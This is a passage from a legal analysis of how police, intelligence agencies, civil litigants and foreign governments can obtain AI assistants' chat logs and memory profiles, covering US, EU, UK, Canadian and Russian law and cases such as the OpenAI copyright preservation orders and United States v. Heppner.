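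OpenAI sometimes reports threats to law enforcement itself. It uses software to flag dangerous chats, and human reviewers then decide whether there is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a Florida man who had told ChatGPT for months how he would rape and kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI in May 2026, and the FBI told the local police, who found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years' probation. OpenAI also told the FBI about a man in Brazil who wanted to hire someone to kill him and his eight-year-old son, and the Brazilian authorities arrested him.

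OpenAI seems to have been right to report both cases. But the company would not tell the reporters how many users it has reported to the police, so outsiders cannot compare these successes with any mistakes. It also has a growing incentive to report, because victims' families may sue if it reports too little, while reporting too much mainly harms users who have done nothing wrong. OpenAI had banned the Tumbler Ridge killer's account without telling the Canadian authorities. Altman later apologised for this, and the company has since said it will be more proactive.

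The Fourth Amendment does little to protect those users, because the police can generally read chats without a warrant once a reviewer has read them. *Wilson* might still help if OpenAI attached a memory profile that the reviewer had not read.

Company policies may widen this route further. According to Tech Jack Solutions (2026), Anthropic's privacy policy has let the company share consumers' conversations with law enforcement on a "good faith belief", without a court order, since July. The policy does not apply to business and developer accounts. If the Stored Communications Act covers Anthropic, a policy cannot add exceptions to it, but the act allows disclosure with a user's consent. Anthropic might argue that users consented by accepting the policy, but that would be weak consent to sending the police a line from the assistant's memory that the user has never read.

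### Buying the data

Agencies can also buy information. If a covered provider sells non-content records to a data broker, the Stored Communications Act does not normally stop the broker from reselling them to the police, because the broker is neither an electronic communication service (ECS) nor a remote computing service (RCS). If a summary is classified as a non-content record, police could therefore buy it from a broker without a court order.

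Agencies have maintained that buying data is not a search. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for location data it bought commercially. *Chatrie* makes that position harder to defend, because the Court found that users do not really share such data. But *Chatrie* was about compelled disclosure, not voluntary sales by brokers.

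The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed most of this gap by barring law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying such records. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate did not. The bill covered data that a broker got from a provider or collected from someone's online account, so it would probably have covered a summary.

None of the large AI companies is known to sell memory profiles. Smaller apps built on their models, or browser extensions that read chats on the screen, are more likely sources. A data broker could buy the chats and use a model to summarize them, so it would not need the company's own summary.

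### Foreign intelligence and section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives intelligence agencies a much wider reach. It lets the government order US companies to hand over the communications of foreigners outside the country without a warrant for each person. A special court approves the programme and its rules once a year. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the agencies use the programme to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of people annually.

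Congress extended Section 702 twice in April 2026, first by ten days and then by 45 (The Washington Times, 2026). The House had passed a three-year renewal that did not require a warrant to look at Americans' data, but the Senate did not take it up, and the provision lapsed on 12 June. McDaniel (2026) explains in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that collection can continue until the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's current approval runs out, and that companies must still comply. The court gave that approval in March for a year, according to Particle News' *Congress Lets Section 702 Expire as FISC Certification Leaves Legal Questions* (2026), so the lapse may make little practical difference before March 2027. Some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge their orders in the meantime, but McDaniel found that advocates on all sides expected such challenges to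 fail.

Section 702 probably covers AI companies. Its scope depends partly on the definitions of ECS and RCS, as Pervaiz notes, but it also reaches other companies with access to communications. Proton, an encrypted email provider that campaigns against the programme, points out that Congress broadened the list of companies covered again in 2024. If a court ruled that an AI company was neither an ECS nor an RCS, its users would lose the protection of the Stored Communications Act, but the company might still have to obey a foreign-intelligence order under section 702.

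How often this happens is almost unknown, because the law lets companies publish only ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 national security demands in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic between 0 and 99 in 2024. These totals include national security letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge but can use only to get limited information about a user's identity, so a letter should not be enough to get a summary.

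Agencies may not use section 702 to target Americans or anyone in the United States, which protects the hypothetical user's own account. But if her sister is a foreigner living abroad whose messages interest an intelligence agency, the agency can collect what the sister's assistant has stored, which may include "sister in the US is probably pregnant". The user never spoke to that assistant, so she has no settings page where she could find that note.

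## Civil suits, preservation orders and use as evidence

A private litigant cannot get a warrant or a 2703(d) order, but may not need either. Suppose the invented user's husband files for divorce and wants the line "probably pregnant, plans to travel in March". His lawyer can subpoena the AI company for it, but sending the user a discovery request, a formal demand for evidence from one party in a lawsuit to another, will usually work better.

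### Asking the company or asking the user

Where the Stored Communications Act covers a company, it blocks civil subpoenas for contents, because section 2702 has no exception for them and courts have generally refused to add one. But if the pregnancy line is only a non-content record, the husband's lawyer could subpoena the company for it, though not for the chats behind it. A detective would need a 2703(d) order for the same record, while the lawyer would only have to sign the subpoena and, if the company objected, persuade a judge that the line was relevant.

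The act binds providers, not users, so a user can't rely on it to refuse a discovery request for documents in her "possession, custody, or control". A memory page that she can open, copy and edit is almost certainly within her control, whether or not she owns the text or wrote it. Divorcing spouses routinely have to download bank statements, which the bank wrote. Private reflections aren't exempt either. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) describes an order in March that required OpenAI to hand over portions of its president's journal.

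It is less clear that she controls what the page leaves out, such as the label "pregnancy, 0.87". Many courts would say she does if a privacy law entitles her to a copy. Some federal courts go further and ask whether a party has the practical ability to get a document. Her husband's lawyer might then argue that she can ask the assistant what information it has about her. That argument should fail because the rules cover existing documents, and the assistant's answer would be a new one that might be different if she asked again the next day.

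A judge can also pressure the user to obtain data that only the company can retrieve. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose the contents of communications with the user's consent. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit* (2008), a federal judge held that the city controlled its officials' text messages, stored by a paging company, because the city could consent to their release. He thought a court could require the city to consent.

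A discovery request must be relevant and proportionate to the case, and a judge can restrict who sees what is produced. These limits matter a lot for a memory profile, which may describe someone's health, job and marriage in one paragraph. In a dispute over a kitchen renovation, the user should be able to produce the lines about the kitchen and withhold the rest.

She also has to be careful about changing the profile, because once she expects a lawsuit, she must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant evidence. If the software rewrites her profile before she has thought about it, a court is unlikely to blame her. But if she deletes "probably pregnant" the day after her husband files for divorce, and the judge finds that she meant to keep it from him, the judge may tell the jury to assume that the lost line was unfavourable to her. Even if the line is false and she is using the memory page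 as intended to correct it, the safe course is to save a copy first.

Chat logs already appear in civil cases. One of the dozen court cases that Waldvogel and De Vynck counted for *The Washington Post* in August 2026 was brought for a 15-year-old identified as R.K.C., whose ChatGPT logs ended up in the defence expert's report. R.K.C.'s law firm said the logs had "no bearing" on how the case was resolved. Logs mattered a good deal in another case. The law firm Alston & Bird describes a March 2026 opinion in which Delaware's Court of Chancery found that a gaming company's chief executive had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching a $500 million acquisition agreement.

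### The order to keep deleted chats

When an AI company is a party to a lawsuit, its users' data may become involved even if the case has nothing to do with them. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's past outputs as evidence. Ona Wang (2025), the magistrate judge handling pretrial disputes over evidence in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. In January 2025 she asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without an order, and the publishers had suggested that the number of deleted chats was significant.

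On 13 May she directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who refused in June to reconsider the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025) reports that he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The order also covered users who may have had other reasons for deleting chats, such as keeping details of their health or marriages private.

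The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests originating in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, many of them news sites. A chat that an American deleted in July 2025 might therefore still be stored after the order ended.

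Wang's order concerned output logs and did not mention memory. It may still have covered some memories, because ChatGPT's older design saved a memory by generating a short text during the chat, and that text might have been in the log. A profile that a background process composes later is less likely to count as output log data. Someone whose lawsuit depended on what the assistant had remembered would presumably ask the judge to name memory in the order.

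A preservation order covering memories would suspend their usual deletion and could also create a record that would not otherwise exist. If OpenAI had to preserve every version of a profile that its software keeps rewriting, it would build up a dated history of each user's profile. The Stored Communications Act would not prevent this, because it limits disclosure, not storage. Police could then seek the history with a warrant, even though the user's settings page would show only the latest version, or nothing if she had deleted everything.

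### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted to read chats that OpenAI still had. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* explains that OpenAI first proposed a sample of 20 million conversations out of tens of billions, and later tried to hand over only those that matched search terms connected with the plaintiffs' works. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample was random and covered December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business, education and API customers.

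Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that, by the publishers' own admission, more than 99.99% of the chats were unrelated to their claims that ChatGPT's outputs infringed their content. That leaves fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million chats. But Wang thought the others could be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defence. For example, OpenAI might want to tell the jury that ChatGPT seldom reproduces articles, and the publishers would need ordinary chats to check this. She relied on three protections for users, listed in Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026): the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order governing how the parties could use the data.

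Stein affirmed her ruling on 5 January 2026. He distinguished *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision in which an appeals court overturned an order giving regulators wiretapped phone calls, partly because the order was not limited to relevant conversations. The people on those calls did not know they were being recorded. He reasoned that ChatGPT's users, by contrast, had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI (quoted in The National Law Review, 2026).

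The comparison with wiretapping is fair, since secret government recording is among the most serious intrusions, but a user's privacy interest can be weaker than a wiretap target's and still be strong. Stein also applied a lenient test. He had only to decide whether Wang's rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. He wrote in January, nearly six months before the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that people do not share data in the relevant sense just by using an ordinary phone service. *Chatrie* does not control private lawsuits, but it weakens the argument that users shared their chats "voluntarily".

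In the March 2026 order that also covered the journal, Wang told OpenAI to produce 88 million more output logs. These dated from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

De-identification would work much less well on memory profiles than on single chats. A chat about nausea with the name removed contains very little to connect it with the woman who wrote it, but a profile links facts about her. If it shows that she doesn't drive, works nights, has a sister abroad and planned to take a bus to a particular city in March, her husband might easily recognise her, and so might a stranger with a few other records. Section 2702 also has no exception for anonymised contents, so a provider that the act covers could object to an order to produce the data even after removing the names.

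### *Heppner* and the 31 documents

Privilege is one of the few ways to keep relevant evidence from an opponent altogether. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, tried to claim it for his conversations with Claude. Prosecutors had charged him with defrauding investors in a public company of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and learned he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defences, and later shared them with his lawyers. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

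In *United States v. Heppner*, Jed Rakoff (2026) held that attorney-client privilege did not cover Heppner's conversations with Claude, for three reasons. First, Claude is not a lawyer. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because under Anthropic's privacy policy the company collected prompts and replies, trained on them and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Third, Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, which says it cannot give any. Rakoff called this last point "a closer call", because Heppner meant to use the resulting reports to talk to his lawyers. If the lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent. But they had not, and giving them the documents afterwards could not make the documents privileged. Rakoff added that if Heppner had typed in anything his lawyers told him, he had given up the privilege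 for that information.

The work-product doctrine, which protects materials prepared for litigation, did not help Heppner either. Rakoff held that it exists to protect lawyers' thinking, and Heppner had acted on his own.

Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality goes too far. Email providers also reserve a right to disclose customers' data in some circumstances, and people don't ordinarily lose privilege by emailing their lawyers through Gmail. Rakoff could answer that Google only carries the email, but that answer works less well for a client who types notes for her lawyer into an online document. By his logic she has shared the notes with a third party, although most people would say she has only written them down. He also cited Stein's January order for the view that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in their chats, a stronger claim than Stein needed to distinguish a wiretap.

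His conclusion on attorney-client privilege is easier to defend than that reasoning, because the privilege covers communications between clients and lawyers, and Heppner was not talking to a lawyer or anyone working for one.

A federal court in Michigan took the opposite approach to work product on the same day that Rakoff ruled from the bench. Sohyon Warner, who was representing herself in a discrimination suit against her former employer, Gilbarco, had used ChatGPT to prepare her filings. The court refused the defendants' request to make her hand over the material. The International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* notes that the protection covered ChatGPT's replies as well as Warner's queries. According to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools*, the court reasoned that people waive work-product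 protection only by disclosing material to an adversary or in a way likely to reach one. It regarded ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, even if there were administrators "somewhere in the background". In a passage quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Impact of Using GenAI on Maintaining Privilege* (2026), the court said a contrary rule would "nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

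In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California treated the prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote while preparing their case as opinion work product, the most strongly protected kind of work product.

*Heppner* and *Warner* conflict less than they seem to. Warner had no lawyer, so a rule that protects only lawyers' thinking would have left her with no protection. Her case was also civil, and the federal civil rule expressly covers documents prepared "by or for" a party, so the Michigan court was right on that wording. Heppner was in a weaker position because he was a criminal defendant with a lawyer, and the FBI had seized his papers under a warrant. It is still odd that he has less protection for thinking about his own defence than a plaintiff has for thinking about her claim.

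### Whether a summary shares a chat's protection

Suppose Warner's assistant had saved the line "thinks her retaliation claim is weaker than her discrimination claim". ChatGPT would have written the line to personalise later answers, not to prepare for a trial, so on its own it does not meet the definition of work product. But it reveals the kind of mental impression that the Michigan court protected. Courts ordinarily protect a document to the extent that it reveals privileged material, whoever wrote it, so a judge who protected the chat should protect this line too. If she deletes the chat, though, she may struggle to show where the line came from.

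Under *Heppner*, a summary of an unprotected chat is also unprotected. A client who follows Rakoff's advice and uses Claude at a lawyer's direction has a stronger claim to protection, but memory creates a new way to lose it. The assistant may repeat a line about the lawyer's strategy in a later chat about something else, which the client then forwards to a friend or business partner. The risk is greater on a work account, where an employee who plans a claim against her employer may leave a summary of the plan in a memory file that the employer's administrators can export. Even a court that followed *Warner* might then find that she had disclosed the plan in a way likely to reach her adversary.

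### The summary as evidence

A lawyer who obtains the pregnancy line still has to persuade a judge to admit it. The hearsay rule generally keeps out statements made outside court when a party offers them to prove that they are true. It does not apply to an opponent's own statements, so the user's messages are easy to admit against her. The summary is not her statement, but the rule may not cover it either. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the rule is "likely to be inapplicable" to AI output, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The user may therefore have no hearsay objection to a summary whose source she cannot question.

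Her opponent might also argue that she adopted the summary, which would make it her own statement. The argument would be strong if she had changed "probably pregnant" to "pregnant", but it should fail if she only opened the page once and left the line alone, because few people proofread everything an assistant stores about them. The editing controls that help her under the Fourth Amendment are therefore a small disadvantage here.

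Authentication is usually simple. The party offering an item must show that it is what they say it is, and the standard is low. An employee of a company such as OpenAI can truthfully certify that, on a certain date, the software stored a line in a certain account saying that the user was pregnant. That proves what was in the profile, but the line itself could be wrong. Rule 901(b)(9) complicates this because it lets a party authenticate a system's output by showing that the system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay that studied federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026, discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability.

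If the husband's lawyer offers the summary to prove what the chats said, a separate rule normally requires the chats themselves. The rule allows a substitute if the originals are gone and the party offering it did not destroy them in bad faith. A user who deletes her chats but forgets to delete the summary may therefore make the less accurate record admissible.

The more important objection is that a model wrote the line and may have been wrong. A human expert's opinion about the user would have to meet Rule 702, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods. Furman's committee worried that lawyers could avoid that rule by offering AI output without an expert. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to the output, and the committee's May 2026 redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system produced it.

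Rule 707 would cover only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The entry "Doesn't drive" would not qualify, because it only repeats what the user said. An inferred diagnosis of depression probably would. The entry "pregnancy, 0.87" falls in between. Anyone might guess that a user is pregnant from her questions about due dates, but the score looks like a technical measurement, and a jury could easily read it as an 87% chance. That reading is correct only if about 87 of every 100 users with that score are pregnant, which someone would have to test.

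The committee's draft note says judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether others can reproduce its output. An assistant's memory would do badly on much of this. The company may have deleted the source records, rewritten the profile several times and replaced the model. Dash and colleagues found that most of ChatGPT's memory entries were grounded in what users had said. That finding would be useful evidence, but it does not measure whether the entries were true, because a model can summarize a user's questions faithfully and still be wrong about the user.

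None of this is law yet, and it may never be. The committee decided in May not to advance Rule 707, and its redraft would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest date for any version at more than three years away. The committee also scheduled a symposium for October to examine whether the rule was needed, and Lawyers for Civil Justice wrote *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* for it. By November, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Unless a new rule is adopted, a user has to rely on the existing ones. They let a judge exclude evidence whose risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, and a seven-word guess with no chats to support it is a good candidate for exclusion.

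A summary can also be admissible even if it is inaccurate. If the user sued the AI company for failing to respond to signs of danger, her lawyer could offer the profile to show what the company's software had recorded about her, rather than to prove that the record was correct.

Many uses of a summary never reach a jury. The rules of evidence mostly do not apply to warrant applications, so a detective can cite the pregnancy line as part of the case for searching the user's phone. A judge will decide how much weight it deserves. In civil discovery, information does not have to be admissible to be obtained. The husband's lawyer can read the line, ask the user about it under oath, and use her answer at trial instead of the line itself.

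## Access by governments outside the United States

A detective in Warsaw, Manchester or Toronto who wants a memory entry such as "probably pregnant, plans to travel in March" must usually get it from an American company. The law of the detective's country determines who must approve the demand, but the US Stored Communications Act may forbid the company from complying.

### How a foreign demand reaches an American company

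The act bars a covered provider from giving contents to a foreign government, with a few exceptions such as emergencies. Foreign governments have traditionally obtained contents through mutual legal assistance, in which they send a request to the US Justice Department and an American prosecutor takes it to an American judge. Foreign police therefore need facts that amount to probable cause, even if their own courts use a different test. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama estimated that requests took an average of about ten months, and software could rewrite a user's profile many times in that period.

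The CLOUD Act of 2018 created a faster route. The United States can sign an agreement with a government whose laws sufficiently protect privacy and the rule of law. The Stored Communications Act then no longer stops providers from answering that government's orders directly, without review by an American judge. Each order must concern a serious crime and a specific person or account, and a judge or other independent authority in the foreign country must be able to review it. An order can't target Americans or anyone in the United States, so it couldn't target the invented user herself.

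The United States' CLOUD Act agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in October 2022, and its agreement with Australia in January 2024. The Justice Department told Congress in late 2024 that the United Kingdom had sent more than 20,000 orders in the first two years of its agreement, nearly all of them to intercept communications. The United States opened talks on similar agreements with the EU in 2019 and with Canada in 2022.

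The CLOUD Act also requires an American provider to produce data that it controls wherever the data are stored, so an American warrant can reach a German user's profile on a server in Frankfurt.

Foreign police may not need a treaty or an agreement to get non-content records. The Stored Communications Act bars companies from volunteering such records to a "governmental entity", but that term covers only American federal and state bodies. If a company decides that the pregnancy line is a record, the act does not stop it from giving the line to any foreign police force that asks. Some providers outside the EU accept direct requests for other non-content data, according to the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023). Whether a summary counts as contents may therefore matter even more to users abroad than to Americans, whose government at least needs a 2703(d) order.

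### The European Union's production orders

That regulation, known as the e-Evidence Regulation, lets authorities in one member state order a provider based or represented in another to produce stored data, wherever the data is stored. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) predicts that Ireland will be central to the new system because so many technology companies are there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have Irish subsidiaries.

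The regulation sorts data into three main categories. Subscriber data are information about the subscription, such as the customer's name, payment details and type of service. Traffic data are information about how the provider delivered the service, such as the time, size and route of a message. Content data are "any data in a digital format" other than subscriber or traffic data. Unlike the American definition, this one does not depend on whether the data concern the meaning of a communication, or on who wrote them. The inferred summary, the label "pregnancy, 0.87" and even an embedding are therefore probably content data by default.

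A prosecutor who wanted easier access would have to argue that a pregnancy is part of a subscriber's identity, like a name or date of birth. That argument should fail. The prosecutor could instead call the pregnancy label traffic data because the company's own system generated it, but this would barely help. Police need the same approval for traffic data as for content, except when they want IP addresses and similar details only to identify a user.

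A judge, court or investigating judge has to issue or validate an order for content, whereas a public prosecutor can order subscriber data without a judge's approval. The offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, with exceptions for some cybercrime, terrorism and child abuse offences. That threshold isn't very high, since ordinary theft carries up to five years in Germany. The order must also be necessary and proportionate, and the authority must have the power to issue a similar order in a domestic case. The regulation does not set a common standard of suspicion like probable cause, so how well a user is protected still depends on national law.

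An AI company might argue that the regulation does not cover it. The recitals exclude online services whose users can communicate only with the provider, unless storing or processing users' data is part of the service and storage is a "defining component" of it. A chatbot that kept no data after each session would have a good case for exclusion, but the case is much weaker for an assistant that keeps a searchable history and a profile of the user. Memory therefore makes these orders more likely to apply to the company. If a court accepted the company's argument, police could still use national powers or older forms of cooperation.

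The provider normally has ten days to send the data, or eight hours in an emergency. An order covers only what the provider stores when the order arrives. It can't require the provider to send later versions of a profile or, it seems, to run a model over old chats to produce a new inference. The regulation is also poorly suited to searches for users with a particular trait, because an order must normally name the user or give a unique identifier such as an account name.

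When an order seeks content, the judge's country must usually notify an authority in the provider's country, which can refuse the order on grounds such as legal privilege, a manifest breach of fundamental rights or, for many offences, the fact that the conduct is legal there. No notice is required if the judge reasonably believes that the crime took place in the judge's own country and that the user lives there. Suppose the invented user lives in Poland, where helping someone to have an abortion is in most cases a crime carrying up to three years in prison, and Polish police are investigating a friend who helped her. An Irish authority might object to the order, but it would not be notified if the judge reasonably believes that those two conditions are met. The company can't object on the ground that the conduct is legal in Ireland, because the regulation reserves that objection for the authority.

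An American company can also receive an order for contents that the Stored Communications Act forbids it to hand over. If no CLOUD Act agreement applies, it can file a reasoned objection within ten days. A court in the country that issued the order then weighs the interests on both sides, considering factors such as where the user lives and what penalties the company would face. The court can uphold the order even if it finds that American law prohibits disclosure. Member states must be able to fine a company that disobeys up to 2% of its worldwide turnover.

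The regulation has applied since 18 August 2026, as scheduled when the European Union adopted it. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, has opened a hub to help authorities draft the orders. *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026), a law-firm note for American providers, calls the system a major change in how European authorities get evidence across borders. National preparations were uneven. According to The Portugal Brief's *A New Law Lets Judicial Authorities Anywhere in the EU Demand Data* (2026), two days after the start date Portugal published its law on the contact points that receive these orders, and it gave providers six months to appoint one.

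### Content and "entity data" in the United Kingdom

British law is clearer than American law about chats but less clear than EU law about summaries. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* defines a communication to include signals "between a person and a thing", so a prompt can qualify even though it goes to a machine. infolaw's *Content versus metadata* explains that content is whatever reveals "anything of what might reasonably be considered to be the meaning" of a communication. The user's questions about nausea and due dates are plainly content.

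Her summary reveals some of that meaning too. But under the act, content must be part of a communication or data "attached to or logically associated with" one. A memory that the assistant saves during a chat and links to it should qualify. A profile that a background process compiles from hundreds of chats is harder to associate with any one of them, although her lawyer could argue that it is associated with all of them.

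If a court rejected that argument, the government could try to classify the profile as *entity data*, which covers data that identify or describe a person or thing. The line "Probably pregnant" describes a person, and the first question in *Annex B*, a government flow chart for classifying data, is whether the data are about a person or thing. The user's best reply is that data about a customer must also relate to the provision of the telecommunications service, and her pregnancy does not. The government could answer that the company keeps the line to tailor its service to her.

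The classification affects who must approve the demand. To intercept content, including stored messages, an agency generally needs a warrant issued by a government minister and approved by a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge. For entity data, the police can usually get approval from an independent office whose officials are not judges, and the crime under investigation need not be serious.

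The Home Office's *Notices regime code of practice* excludes from communications data, the less protected category, anything in a communication that reveals its meaning "other than inferred meaning". The statute points to a narrow reading of that phrase, although a police lawyer might argue that it covers an inferred summary, which could then get less protection. The statute disregards only "any meaning arising from the fact of the communication" or from data about its transmission. A call to a clinic at midnight, for example, suggests something about the caller even if nobody hears what was said. Open Rights Group's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a campaign group's guide, takes the rule to cover any inference from details such as timing and location. "Works nights", inferred from login times, would therefore not be content, while a pregnancy inferred from the words of a chat still could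 be.

British police can also seek evidence from an American company under the agreement with the United States, using a 2019 act that lets a Crown Court judge make an overseas production order for electronic data. Outside terrorism investigations, the act excludes confidential personal records, including records about someone's physical or mental health. Parliament was presumably thinking of doctors' files. The exclusion would not cover the line "Plans to travel in March", but if the AI company owes the user a duty of confidence, her lawyer could reasonably argue that the pregnancy line is a health record and that the judge cannot order its disclosure.

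### Apple and the technical capability notice

The British government can also require a company to remain able to read its users' data. Under section 253 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister can give a telecommunications operator a *technical capability notice* if it is necessary and proportionate and a Judicial Commissioner approves. The notice can require the company to remove encryption that the company itself applied. The authorities still need a warrant or other authorisation to obtain anyone's data. The minister must consult the company beforehand and consider whether compliance is technically feasible. A notice can bind a company outside the United Kingdom, and the recipient may not reveal that it exists without permission.

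Apple received such a notice over Advanced Data Protection, an optional iCloud feature that keeps the encryption keys on users' devices so that Apple cannot read what they store. Apple withdrew the feature from the United Kingdom in February 2025 and brought a claim against the government. In August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had "agreed to drop its mandate". However, the *Financial Times* reported in October that the government had issued a new order in September. According to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the first claim ended in October after the government revised its demand, and British users still could not get the feature.

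Apple began a second claim in July 2026. The British government did not want to say publicly whether any notice existed. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment of 19 November (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026) recounts a letter in which two members of the US Congress said that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter in further detail with Congress.

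The judges rejected the British government's position and confirmed that it had served Apple with a secret encryption notice (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). *The Ticker Tape* (Keenan and Basri, 2026) describes this as the first time a court has publicly confirmed such a notice against the government's wishes. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. It expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027, with important parts in private.

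The government told Martin that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability" to help police and intelligence agencies. Its concern is serious, because a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's house, but encryption can leave a warrant with no effect. However, a capability that Apple keeps for one suspect affects every user of the service and gives hackers something to steal.

The government has little need for such a notice today for most assistant memory, because the company's servers have to read the memory to use it. A notice would matter if a company encrypted memory so that the company itself could no longer read it. The EU's production orders differ because the regulation requires a provider to hand over encrypted data as they are but does not require it to decrypt them.

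### Canada's production orders and digital breadcrumbs

Canada's Criminal Code largely avoids the classification problem. A judge or justice can order a company to produce any document or data it holds if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit an offence and that the data will provide evidence of it. This standard is close to probable cause. Orders that require only reasonable suspicion are available for narrow categories such as tracking data and transmission data, which excludes anything that reveals the "substance, meaning or purpose" of a communication.

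A memory entry such as "probably pregnant" fits none of the narrow categories, so police should need the general order to get it, whether the entry counts as the meaning of a message or as the company's own note. That is less certain for an entry such as "at the hospital every Tuesday", because tracking data, one of the narrow categories, include data about a person's location.

Officers can act faster to stop the data from disappearing by issuing a preservation demand, which requires only reasonable suspicion and no judge's approval. The demand lasts 21 days in a Canadian investigation and 90 days if the offence was committed under foreign law. To have the data preserved longer in a Canadian case, police can ask a judge for a preservation order.

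Canada's Supreme Court has also taken a broader view of privacy than *Miller*, the American decision on bank records. In *R. v. Spencer* (2014), police had found someone sharing child sexual abuse images and asked the internet provider, without a court order, who was using the IP address. The provider gave them the name of Matthew Spencer's sister, with whom he lived. The court held that the request was a search because the name connected a particular person to online activity. It rejected the government's argument that a name and address reveal very little, but still let the prosecution use the evidence.

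*R. v. Bykovets* (2024) extended this reasoning to the IP address itself. Police in Calgary were investigating fraudulent purchases from a liquor shop and got two IP addresses from the company that processed its payments. The court held, by five votes to four, that police had needed judicial authorisation to get them. Justice Andromache Karakatsanis called an IP address the first "digital breadcrumb" that can lead to a person's identity. She thought courts should consider what data can reveal when combined with other information, including information held by private companies. The dissenters said that these addresses revealed little more on their own than the name of an internet provider, and that police already needed an order to identify the subscriber.

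Both approaches support requiring police to get a judge's authorization before obtaining the user's summary. The software has already combined her information, which is what worried Karakatsanis, and the summary is revealing on its own, which should satisfy the dissenters. The majority's approach matters more for a label stored under an account number, because the label doesn't name anyone but police could link it to a person with one further request.

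The government has since tried to expand police powers. Bill C-2, introduced in June 2025, proposed letting police demand some basic information about a customer without a warrant, such as whether a company had provided services to that person. It also proposed an order for subscriber information, available on reasonable suspicion, and a power to make electronic service providers build the means to give authorised access. Its definition of those providers was broad enough to include AI companies. An assistant's inferences should not count as subscriber information, but the bill's definition included information relating to the services a customer receives, and a prosecutor could try to stretch that phrase to cover them. After strong criticism, the government put many of the bill's border measures into a separate bill, C-12, that October, without the access powers.

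In 2018 British Columbia's Court of Appeal held that a judge could issue a production order against Craigslist, an American company that did business in the province only online. But such an order is difficult to enforce abroad, so it may not be enough to get the data. Civil litigants face similar difficulties, which is one reason to sue in the United States, as families from Tumbler Ridge did.

### Direct access in Russia

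A summary's legal category matters only if the authorities have to ask for the summary. In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russian law required phone companies to install equipment giving the security services direct access to communications. Officers formally needed a judge's permission to listen to someone's calls, but they did not have to show the company that permission. The court considered this system particularly prone to abuse.

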